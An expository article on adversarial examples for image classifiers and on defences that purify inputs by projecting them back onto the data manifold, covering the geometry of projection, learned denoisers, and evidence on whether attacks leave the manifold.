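# Off-manifold adversarial examples and defences that project inputs back onto the data manifold

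## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and the idea of restoring an input

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network so that its labels agree as often as possible with the labels people gave to a large set of examples. Researchers then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. Much of the work on attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing.

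An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, though a person would still give it the original label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one demonstration, a network classified a set of different pictures as "ostrich" after changes that a viewer can hardly see.

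Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that the digits were barely readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

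Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Training drives down a number called the loss, J, which is high when the network's answer is wrong. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how the loss responds to a small change in each one, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises it:

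x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label and x′ the adversarial example. Stronger attacks take many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time.

### Budgets, scores and attackers

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture of the cat with one of a lorry. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, usually as a bound on a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

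The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled from 0 to 1. The two budgets allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a change of L2 length about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget, however, lets the attacker change a single value by half its range if the others stay the same.

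Both budgets rest on the assumption that a small perturbation under the chosen norm does not change the true label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly. They defend the bounds as a well-defined minimum, since a model that fails against attackers limited by such a bound will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

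Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. This reported figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which counts only the inputs for which the model gives the right label at every point within the budget. Nobody can check all those points, and a better attack may find failures that earlier ones missed.

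*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists the clean and robust accuracy of published defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses its data to calculate how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Of 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, the most robust under the 8/255 budget has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

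The significance of a robust accuracy figure depends on what the attacker knew about the defence. In some evaluations, the attacker is unaware of the defence and attacks only the bare classifier. Carlini and colleagues call a defence's success against such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, with full use of knowledge about it. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the designer of a system assumes that the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but the algorithm counts as public.

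Adaptive attacks are hard to do well, partly because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless or misleading to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. A standard attack then fails and the defence looks strong, until somebody estimates the gradients another way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed those defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

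### The manifold hypothesis

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Suppose the photograph shows a mug on a turntable, lit by a lamp, and only the angle of the turntable and the height and direction of the lamp can change. Turning the mug a little moves the point a little. As the three settings run through all their values, the point sweeps out a curved three-dimensional surface inside the much larger space.

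Mathematicians call a surface of this kind a manifold. It may bend, but a small enough patch of it looks flat. The ambient dimension is the number of raw coordinates, here 3,072. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions you can move in without leaving the surface, here three. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that natural data in general lie on or near a surface whose intrinsic dimension is far lower than the ambient dimension.

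*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images, but repeats two observations in favour of an approximate version. Changing the brightness or contrast of a photograph gives close neighbours that are also plausible photographs, and pixels chosen at random practically never form a picture. *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) adds the example of a film of a dog walking in a park. Two frames can lie very close together in pixel distance, yet not every image within that distance of the first frame looks real. Some directions from a natural image therefore lead to other natural images, but many more do not. These observations show that natural images are rare and have natural neighbours, but not that they form a clean surface with a definite dimension.

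The clean surface is an idealisation. Cameras add noise, so a real photograph lies close to the surface at best. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) models this by drawing a point from the manifold and adding a random vector to it, which spreads the data into a thin layer around the surface.

Natural data also seem to come in several pieces. One can imagine gradually bending any handwritten 2 into any other while it remains a 2, but a gradual change from a 2 to an 8 probably passes through shapes that are neither. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) tested this indirectly in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. Many image generators apply a continuous function to random numbers drawn from one connected region, so their images must also form one connected set. If the real data are in pieces, such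 a generator has to produce some images in the gaps, and a separate generator for each class should do better.

On handwritten digits, splitting the data by class lowered the FID score, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 19.1 to 13.5 with the same computing budget. On pictures of clothing, the score fell from 51.2 to 36.8. Splitting the data at random made both scores worse, so the extra generators alone do not explain the gain. Splitting by class worked less well on harder datasets. On photographs of house numbers, the random split scored at least as well, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, splitting by class made the results worse. Brown and colleagues attributed the CIFAR-100 result to the small number of images per class.

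They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class separately, and the estimates varied widely between classes in five of six datasets, as one would expect if an 8 takes more numbers to describe than a 1. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that data lie on a union of manifolds rather than a single one. So "the data manifold" is best read as shorthand for a union of surfaces of different dimensions, each with some thickness.

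### The way back, in four claims

If natural images lie on this surface and an attack pushes one of them off, the obvious remedy is to move it back before classification. Jang and colleagues describe this as pulling the input back to the manifold. The strict version of this operation is projection, which sends an input to the nearest point of the data manifold. Purification is a looser and now more common term for any processing by a generative model that is meant to remove an adversarial perturbation before classification. Research on image generators still uses the idea of returning inputs to the manifold. For example, *Fragile by Design* (2025) describes purification as "projecting inputs back onto the manifold of clean data".

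The remedy works only if four things are true:

1. Natural inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold.
2. Attacks push inputs off that manifold.
3. A model trained on natural inputs can learn the way back.
4. The classifier gives the right label once the input is back.

Defences of this kind usually assume the first claim, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) still describes it as the common assumption of manifold-based methods. Jang and colleagues give an argument for the second. They assume that each class has its own manifold, that the manifolds do not touch, and that the classifier separates them perfectly. Every point on a manifold then gets the right label, so an attacker must move an input off the manifolds to get it misclassified.

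The argument is valid, but it derives the second claim from the fourth. It assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes on natural data, and no real classifier meets that condition. Even the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies one natural test image in 200. An attacker may be able to reach such a mistake through an on-manifold change, which moves the input along the manifold to another natural-looking input. Projection can't undo this change because the input is still on the manifold, so it can help only against off-manifold changes.

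The third claim is stronger than it may seem. We have only a finite sample of points from the true manifold, so a model trained on them will be wrong in places. A few errors hardly matter for ordinary inputs, but an attacker will look for the inputs that the model maps to the wrong place. The model is also usually a neural network, the same kind of system that proved so easy to fool. In *MagNet*, which describes one of the first defences of this type, Meng and Chen (2017) point out that an attacker with full knowledge of the system can attack the repair step and the classifier as a single composite classifier.

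### Retraining and rejecting

The main alternative to repairing the input is adversarial training, which changes the classifier. During training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current network and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Adversarial training is the standard against which other defences have to compete, but it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 budget with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found them 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images on average. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) also note in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that most adversarial training protects only against the kind of attack used in training, and that it usually takes more computation than standard training.

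A defender can also try to detect suspicious inputs and refuse to classify them. Detection has not proved easy, even though, unlike repair, it does not require working out what the image originally showed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason by showing that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust up to distance ε, meaning that it either correctly labels or rejects any input within ε of a natural image. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered input for a point that the detector accepts,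 and returns that point's label. If the detector accepts the original image, the search must succeed, because the original is within range. Any other accepted point lies within ε of the original, so its label is also correct. The new classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2, but the search is hopelessly slow.

The construction is itself a kind of repair, since it swaps the input for a nearby acceptable one. Tramèr used the result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, which is a good reason to doubt the claims. Detection also leaves the user without an answer. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) go on to repair the input because, they argue, in many settings somebody needs the correct label despite the attack.

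Repair has practical advantages over both alternatives. The defender can put the repair step in front of a classifier that is already in use, without retraining it. The generative model learns only from natural images, so the defender does not need to predict the attack. *NADD* (2026) presents purification as a complement to adversarial training because generalising to new attacks without retraining remains largely unsolved. The two methods can also be used together, and Song and colleagues reported their best results with a classifier that had been adversarially trained.

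These advantages are real, but training a defence without assuming a particular attack does not guarantee that it resists every attack. The defence can also harm ordinary inputs, because every image goes through the repair step, attacked or not, and an imperfect generative model will damage some that were fine.

### The models that do the repair

A generative model learns the distribution of natural data from examples, so that it can produce new examples or estimate how probable a given one is. Four kinds of generative model matter most for restoring inputs.

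An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input from a simpler internal description. MagNet passes each image through one, which is meant to keep only the natural part. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, row by row, and so assigns a probability to the whole image. PixelDefend uses one to look for a more probable image close to the input. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into an image and a discriminator trained to tell such images from real ones. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) searches the generator's possible outputs for the one closest to the input and classifies that instead. A diffusion model is trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, first adds noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it.

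## What an exact projection can and cannot repair

Suppose a defender knows the data manifold exactly and can compute the nearest natural image to any input. This defence has no error from learning the manifold, so any attack that still succeeds shows a limit of projection itself.

### The nearest point

The distance from an input x to a manifold M is the length of the shortest line from x to M. The nearest-point projection P sends x to the end of that line:

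dist(x, M) = the minimum of |x − y| over all y in M

P(x) = the point y of M that attains this minimum

If M is a circle of radius 1 around the origin, P(x) is x divided by its length. The formula fails at the centre, which is equally far from every point of the circle. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) gives the standard terms for this problem. The medial axis is the set of points that have two or more nearest points on M, and the reach is the smallest distance between M and its medial axis. The tube of width h consists of all points within distance h of M. If h is less than the reach, every point in the tube has exactly one nearest point on M.

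The medial axis of a circle is its centre, so the reach equals the radius. The reach is never larger than the radius of the sharpest curve in the surface, so a tight bend makes it small. Two parts of the manifold that pass close to each other have the same effect. If they come within 0.3 of each other, the point halfway between them has two nearest points on the manifold, and the reach is at most 0.15. Herbert Federer introduced the reach in 1959 and proved that every smooth surface of finite extent and without edges has a reach greater than zero (*Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference*, 2020).

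Even beyond the reach, almost every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold, a classical result quoted in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023). Projection is therefore still defined at almost every input, but two inputs that are very close together on opposite sides of the medial axis can have nearest points that are far apart.

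### The separation guarantee

Suppose that each class has its own manifold and that any two of these manifolds are at least s apart. An attacker takes a clean input x from one class and adds a perturbation of length e, with e less than s/2, to get x′. Three steps show where projection sends x′:

1. The clean input x lies on the right class manifold, so x′ is at most e from that manifold.
2. Every point of another class is at least s from x, and therefore at least s − e from x′. Since e is less than s/2, this distance is greater than e.
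3. The nearest point p therefore lies on the right class manifold. It is at most e from x′, and x′ is e from x, so p is at most 2e from x.

The argument uses only the triangle inequality. It holds even if the nearest point is not unique, because all the nearest points lie on the right class manifold.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) describes the same limit in terms of the decision axis, the set of points where two or more class manifolds are tied for nearest. The decision axis comes within s/2 of the data where the classes are closest, and an attacker who can cross it can make projection pick the wrong class.

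Two concentric circles, each holding one class, show what an exact projection can and cannot repair. The inner circle has radius 1 and the outer circle has radius 1.3. The gap s is 0.3, so the guarantee covers any perturbation shorter than s/2 = 0.15. The attacker starts from (1, 0) on the inner circle.

| Push | Point after the push | Distance to inner circle | Distance to outer circle | Projection |
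|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 outward | (1.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | (1, 0), the clean input |
| 0.2 outward | (1.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | (1.3, 0), the wrong class |
| 0.2 inward | (0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | (1, 0), the clean input |
| 0.1 sideways | (1, 0.1) | 0.005 | 0.295 | (0.995, 0.0995), further round the inner circle |

Projection lengthens the outward push from 0.2 to 0.3 and turns an ambiguous point into an ordinary member of the other class. A classifier with its boundary at radius 1.25 would have labelled the pushed point correctly, but it mislabels the projected point. The inward push of 0.2 does no harm, because there is no other class on that side.

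Classes in real image datasets appear to be separated by more than twice the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between each image in four datasets and the closest image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. Half of 0.212 is 0.106, more than three times the budget. The smallest gap in any of the datasets was 0.094, in a set of house-number photographs, after they removed three duplicated or very noisy examples. Half of that is 0.047, about one and a half times the budget.

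These figures are encouraging, but they are gaps between samples. The manifolds may come closer together in regions the samples don't cover, and Yang and colleagues say their measurements do not establish perfect robustness for the underlying distribution. They argue that such close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

The guarantee also requires the projection and the attacker's budget to use the same norm. Defences usually look for the nearest image in Euclidean distance, while the usual budget on CIFAR-10 limits the largest change to any pixel value (the L-infinity norm). A perturbation within that budget can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so the guarantee for a Euclidean projection would need classes about 3.5 apart in Euclidean distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two concentric spheres, the boundary that best resists L-infinity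 attacks is closer to the inner sphere in Euclidean distance than the boundary halfway between the spheres is, by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension.

### What the classifier still has to do

Under this guarantee, projection returns the input to the right class manifold, but not necessarily to the clean image. The projected point can be anywhere on that manifold within 2e of the clean image. The classifier therefore has to label every point in that region correctly, and projection does not ensure this.

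A defender who knew the manifold of each class would not need a separate classifier. Yang and colleagues prove that assigning each input the label of the nearest class manifold is correct for every perturbation shorter than half the gap between classes. A generative model trained on unlabelled images can at best learn the union of the manifolds, without the labels. A separate classifier must then assign the labels, and an attacker can exploit any mistake it makes on the patch.

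### Along the surface and across it

At any point of a smooth manifold, the directions that run along the surface form a flat space called the tangent space. Its dimension is the intrinsic dimension d. All the directions at right angles to it are normal directions, and there are D − d of these, where D is the ambient dimension. Any perturbation δ is the sum of a tangential part and a normal part:

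δ = δ_T + δ_N

Projection treats the two parts quite differently. Permenter and Yuan quote the exact result for normal perturbations: if δ has no tangential part and is shorter than the reach, then P(x + δ) = x, and the repair is perfect. For a small perturbation in any direction, *Approximating functions on stratified sets* (2012) gives the general rule that the derivative of P at a point of the manifold is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space. In other words,

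P(x + δ) ≈ x + δ_T

The sideways push in the table moves the point 0.1 along the tangent at (1, 0), and after projection the point is still 0.0996 from where it started. If the classifier mislabels a short arc of the inner circle about 6 degrees away, the attack succeeds, and the projected point looks like any other natural input.

Random noise is mostly normal to the manifold. It has no preferred direction, so on average a fraction d/D of its squared length lies along the manifold. If 32 by 32 colour images had an intrinsic dimension of 20, the fraction would be 20/3,072, or about 0.65%. The tangential part would have about 8% of the length of the noise, and projection would remove almost everything else. This is why denoising works so well, but the same success may not carry over to attacks, because their directions are not random.

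But an attacker can choose the direction. A purely tangential perturbation moves the image about twelve times as far along the manifold as random noise of the same total length. The attacker doesn't need to know where the tangent space is, because the attack can follow the gradient of the loss through the projection and the classifier together. By the chain rule, this gradient at a point on the manifold is the tangential part of the classifier's own gradient, so it contains only directions that the projection doesn't remove.

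A tangential attack can succeed only if the classifier makes errors on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) found such errors in networks trained on two concentric spheres.

### How far projection stretches a difference

Projection can also magnify a change. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* gives the standard bound. If the manifold has reach r, and two inputs x and x′ both lie within h of it, with h less than r, then

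|P(x) − P(x′)| ≤ r / (r − h) · |x − x′|

Close to the surface, the factor is close to 1 and projection barely stretches distances. As the distance h approaches the reach, the factor grows without limit. On the circle of radius 1, two neighbouring points at radius 0.5 end up twice as far apart after projection, and two at radius 0.1 end up ten times as far apart. Outside the circle, projection brings points closer together, so the bound describes the worst case, which occurs on the inside of the curve.

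The bound strengthens the separation guarantee when the class manifold curves gently. In the circles example, a push of 0.1 from the inner circle stays on that circle's side of the gap, so the circle's reach of 1 applies. The projected point is therefore at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, from the clean input, whereas the triangle inequality allows 0.2.

Ordinary noise can help an attacker. If camera noise has already moved a photograph away from the manifold by nine tenths of the reach, projection can amplify a further small perturbation by up to a factor of ten.

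### Denoising as approximate projection

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so a practical defence needs a learned substitute for P. Denoisers are a natural candidate. If we add Gaussian noise of variance t to every coordinate of the data, the density of the noisy data at a point x is an average of exp(−|x − y|²/2t) over all points y of the manifold. When t is small, the points nearest to x contribute far more than the rest, so the logarithm of the density is roughly −dist(x, M)²/2t.

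The gradient of this logarithm is called the score, and diffusion models learn it. The gradient of half the squared distance is x − P(x), so near the manifold

score(x) ≈ (P(x) − x) / t

Multiplying the score by t and adding x gives approximately P(x). An ideal denoiser uses exactly this calculation to estimate the clean image.

If some natural images are more common than others, the score has a component tangential to the manifold as well as a normal one. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) proves that the tangential component becomes negligible beside the normal one as the noise shrinks. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which the manifold is a flat subspace. The score then splits exactly into a part along the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part points straight back to the subspace,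 with a strength proportional to the distance.

Permenter and Yuan turned the resemblance between denoising and projection into a testable condition. They call a denoiser an approximate projection if its output is within η · dist(x, M) of P(x), for some constant η below 1. The condition applies only when σ√D, the typical length of noise at the level σ given to the denoiser, is close to the distance from x to the manifold. They show that the condition is reasonable for random noise shorter than the manifold's reach. For such noise, an oracle that always returns the clean image differs from the projection by about √(d/D) times the distance to the manifold, or 8% of that distance in the example with intrinsic dimension d = 20.

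Permenter and Yuan's evidence covers random noise and the points that an image generator passes through. They followed 10,000 sampling runs on CIFAR-10 and found that an ideal denoiser's error was small at every step. The theory does not guarantee a small error for an input that lies between two data points, and they suggest that such inputs do not arise in practice. Nothing steers a sampler toward these inputs, but an attacker has good reason to seek them out, because a small change to the input there changes the output most.

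*Denoising as Projection* (2026) separates a denoiser's error into tangential and normal parts. It studies an algorithm that alternates between reducing an objective and denoising, and proves that the iterates stay near the manifold if the denoiser is accurate enough and the steps are small. The algorithm is useful for design problems whose solutions must look like natural data. An attacker could presumably run the same loop with the classifier's loss as the objective to search for on-manifold inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

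### Learning the projection from examples

A denoiser trained on a finite set of images can learn the wrong surface. As the noise shrinks, a perfectly accurate score for the training data points to the nearest training image rather than to the manifold between the images, so the repair amounts to finding the closest training image.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is correct for every perturbation up to length e if no point of the manifold is further than s − 2e from an example of its own class, where s is the distance between the classes. In the circles example with e = 0.1, s − 2e is 0.1, and about 32 evenly spaced points on the inner circle and 41 on the outer one suffice. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, which rules out the method for any rich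 set of images.

Chen and Slepčev (2026), in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support*, try to learn the surface between the examples directly. In their theory, the ideal map T, defined on a tube of width δ around the manifold, is the one that minimises the sum of four penalties:

- The first is the average of |T(x) − x|² over points of the manifold. It makes T leave natural inputs where they are.
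- The second is the average of |DT(x)(T(x) − x)|² over the tube, where DT is the derivative of T. It makes T constant along the line from x to T(x), so that every point on this line has the same destination.
- The third penalises any output that lies further than a small tolerance from the manifold.
- The fourth penalises any input that T moves by more than δ.

Each penalty rules out a different false solution. A map that leaves every point in place fully satisfies the first two, but it also leaves off-manifold inputs where they are, which the third penalizes. A map that moves points onto the manifold along slanted lines can satisfy the first three, but it must move points at the edge of the tube by more than δ, because only the perpendicular route is as short as δ.

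The recovery theorem assumes that the manifold is known when the penalties are computed. If δ is less than a third of the reach and the tolerance is less than half of δ, the outputs of every smooth map that minimises the first three penalties are exactly the points of the manifold. A map that minimises all four is the nearest-point projection.

With n training examples, the accuracy depends on the sample spacing h, the largest distance from any point of the manifold to the closest example. Chen and Slepčev state that the surface produced by any minimising map then lies within a distance of order h²/δ of the true manifold. They give this result informally, and the proof is to appear in a companion paper that is still in preparation. For random samples from a d-dimensional manifold, the spacing is of order

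h ~ (log n / n)^(1/d)

Because of the exponent 1/d, dense sampling takes a very large amount of data. With d = 20, halving the spacing takes about 2²⁰, or a million, times as much data. The error bound falls faster than the spacing because it contains h², so halving the bound for a fixed δ takes about 2¹⁰, or a thousand, times as much. The theorem applies only once the spacing is a small fraction of δ, which must be a small fraction of the reach.

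Experiments on artificial data show the same growth on a smaller scale. Chen and Slepčev trained on tori, the generalisations of a circle to more dimensions, using only the first three penalties, which already gave projections close to perpendicular. They looked for the smallest training set that brought the average distance between the outputs and the true surface below 0.02. They needed 30 examples in one dimension, 450 in three and 4,829 in five, or roughly 9 × 3.6^d in d dimensions. At d = 20, the same formula would give about a trillion. Extrapolating from five dimensions to twenty is risky, and images are not tori, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, far fewer than the formula would require.

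The method also worked with noise much larger than the theory allows. In one experiment, Chen and Slepčev placed a circle of radius 1 in a space of 256 dimensions and trained the map on noise of radius 16, although the circle's reach is 1. The outputs were on average 0.0057 from the circle. This distance does not show whether an output is near the point where its input began, so a map could score well while moving inputs far around the circle. That is acceptable for generating new samples, which was the purpose of the experiments, but in a defence it could change the label.

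### Bridges between the classes

Another difficulty remains even with more data. A continuous generator G with connected inputs must produce some images in the gaps between separate classes. This difficulty is behind the experiments of Brown and colleagues. Suppose that G sends one latent vector (a list of random numbers) to the inner circle of the earlier example and another to the outer circle. As you move gradually from the first latent vector to the second, the radius of the output must change continuously from 1 to 1.3, so somewhere on the way it equals 1.15, where there are no data.

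Jang and colleagues proved a more careful version of this argument. Because a Gaussian distribution has no edge, they consider the region where the density of G's outputs exceeds a threshold, rather than all the points G can produce. Suppose that the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data has separate pieces, and that the pieces are far apart compared with the noise in the data. Then, whatever the training method, the region where G concentrates its outputs has a different number of pieces from the region where the data concentrate. G therefore produces some points with appreciable density where natural data are rare. A defence that searches the outputs of G for the one closest to the input can return such a point, which is unlike anything the classifier has had to label.

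Jang and colleagues tested the effect on three sets of curves in the plane. They moved points 0.2 away from each curve, at right angles to it, then searched a generator's outputs for the closest match and measured its distance from the original point. An exact projection would have returned the original point. On two concentric circles, the average error was 0.699 with a generator that did not distinguish between the classes and 0.180 with one that had a separate Gaussian for each class. On two interlocking half-moons, the errors were 0.647 and 0.148.

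Some of this improvement comes from where the search starts, rather than from removing the bridges. A search that starts on the wrong curve can get stuck there, and the class-aware version avoided this by starting a search on every curve. Jang and colleagues later gave both versions the same number of starting points, and the class-aware generator's decision boundaries still looked better when plotted. But even that generator left the points on the circles, on average, about as far from their original positions as the attack had moved them.

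The obstacle also applies to defences that don't use a generator with a latent space. The exact projection onto the two circles is discontinuous because its output jumps from the inner circle to the outer one at radius 1.15. A neural network that repairs images is normally a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce this jump. It is also defined on all of pixel space, which is connected, so if it maps each circle to itself, it must send some inputs between the circles to points between them. Chen and Slepčev's theorem avoids this problem because it covers only a narrow tube, which splits into separate pieces around separate manifolds. Within the tube, a continuous map can be exactly right. In the gap between the pieces, the network must make a transition somewhere, but not necessarily halfway, where it would be safest for both classes.

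### Average error and worst error

Training makes a learned projection accurate on average over random inputs from the tube. This gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the input with the largest error. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the average error can be very small even if almost every input is close to one with a large error.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show this with a linear classifier. Take a CIFAR-10 image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each of its 3,072 values. The noise has a typical length of 5.54. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of these noisy images, the nearest error lies at distance

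−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For μ = 1%, this is about 0.23. The classifier is right on 99% of random changes of length 5.54, yet a change less than one twentieth as long defeats it.

The gap arises because random noise spreads its length over all the dimensions. Noise of length 5.54 typically moves the image by only about 0.1 in any one direction. If the noise pushes the image across the boundary once in a hundred tries, the boundary must be about 2.3 standard deviations away in some direction, and an attacker can move the image directly in that direction. Ford and colleagues checked several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and found that most test images had an error at about the distance the linear formula predicts.

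For images with Gaussian noise, a related bound needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a system is wrong on a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of them lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The system can be a classifier alone or a learned projection followed by a classifier. The bound also applies to the learned projection by itself if an error is defined as an input that the projection sends too far from its true nearest point on the manifold.

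With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of one in a million in the noise around an image, the bound is 0.475, which is within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The bound exceeds 0.5 only if the error rate is below about one in 3.5 million. A defender who tests ten thousand random noisy copies of the image and finds no error still can't tell whether the rate is that low.

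## Where adversarial examples lie relative to the data

Projection can help only if attacks push inputs off the data manifold. Checking this requires knowing where the manifold is, and nobody knows that for photographs. Some studies therefore use artificial data with a known manifold. Others estimate the manifold from neighbouring images or treat a generative model's outputs as the manifold. Their answers differ widely, and much of the difference comes from these choices.

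### Errors on an exact manifold

The concentric circles of the previous section are a small version of an experiment that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) described in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. They placed one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The data manifold is known exactly, and so is the label of every point on it. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

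They then attacked the network without leaving the manifold. Each step of the attack moves a point slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales it to its original length. This puts the point back on its own sphere, so its true label can't change. After up to 1,000 steps, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because these errors are already on the manifold, projecting them onto it exactly would not remove them.

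A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It applies the isoperimetric argument from the previous section to the sphere itself instead of to noise. If a model is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the mean distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

with Φ as before. For n = 500 and an error rate of one in ten million, which a test of this size could easily miss, the limit is about 0.23.

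Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which let them check the boundary exactly. With 50 million training points, the boundary lay entirely between the two spheres, so there were no adversarial examples on the manifold. With one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along more than half of its 500 axes.

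The spheres experiment shows that on-manifold errors can surround the data even when a classifier looks perfect. It is a poor guide to how often attacks on images leave the manifold, because a sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so only one of 500 independent directions leads off it. For an image manifold with 20 intrinsic dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, almost every direction leads off it. The attack also found no errors when the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, although this does not prove that there were none.

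The theorem also does not account for adversarial examples on real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at a mean distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a mean distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required.

### How far attacks move from the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, directly measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They made a dataset called FONTS by drawing the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them at random. Because they knew the whole drawing process, they could search for the image closest to an adversarial example among those the process could produce. Their attack could change each pixel by up to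 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

The search nearly always ended at the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was almost the same as the length of the perturbation. This means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they had to estimate the manifold. They used the flat space that passes through the clean image in the directions of 50 nearby training images. Song and colleagues had already reported that a generative model assigned low probabilities to adversarial images, which is less direct evidence that these images lie off the manifold.

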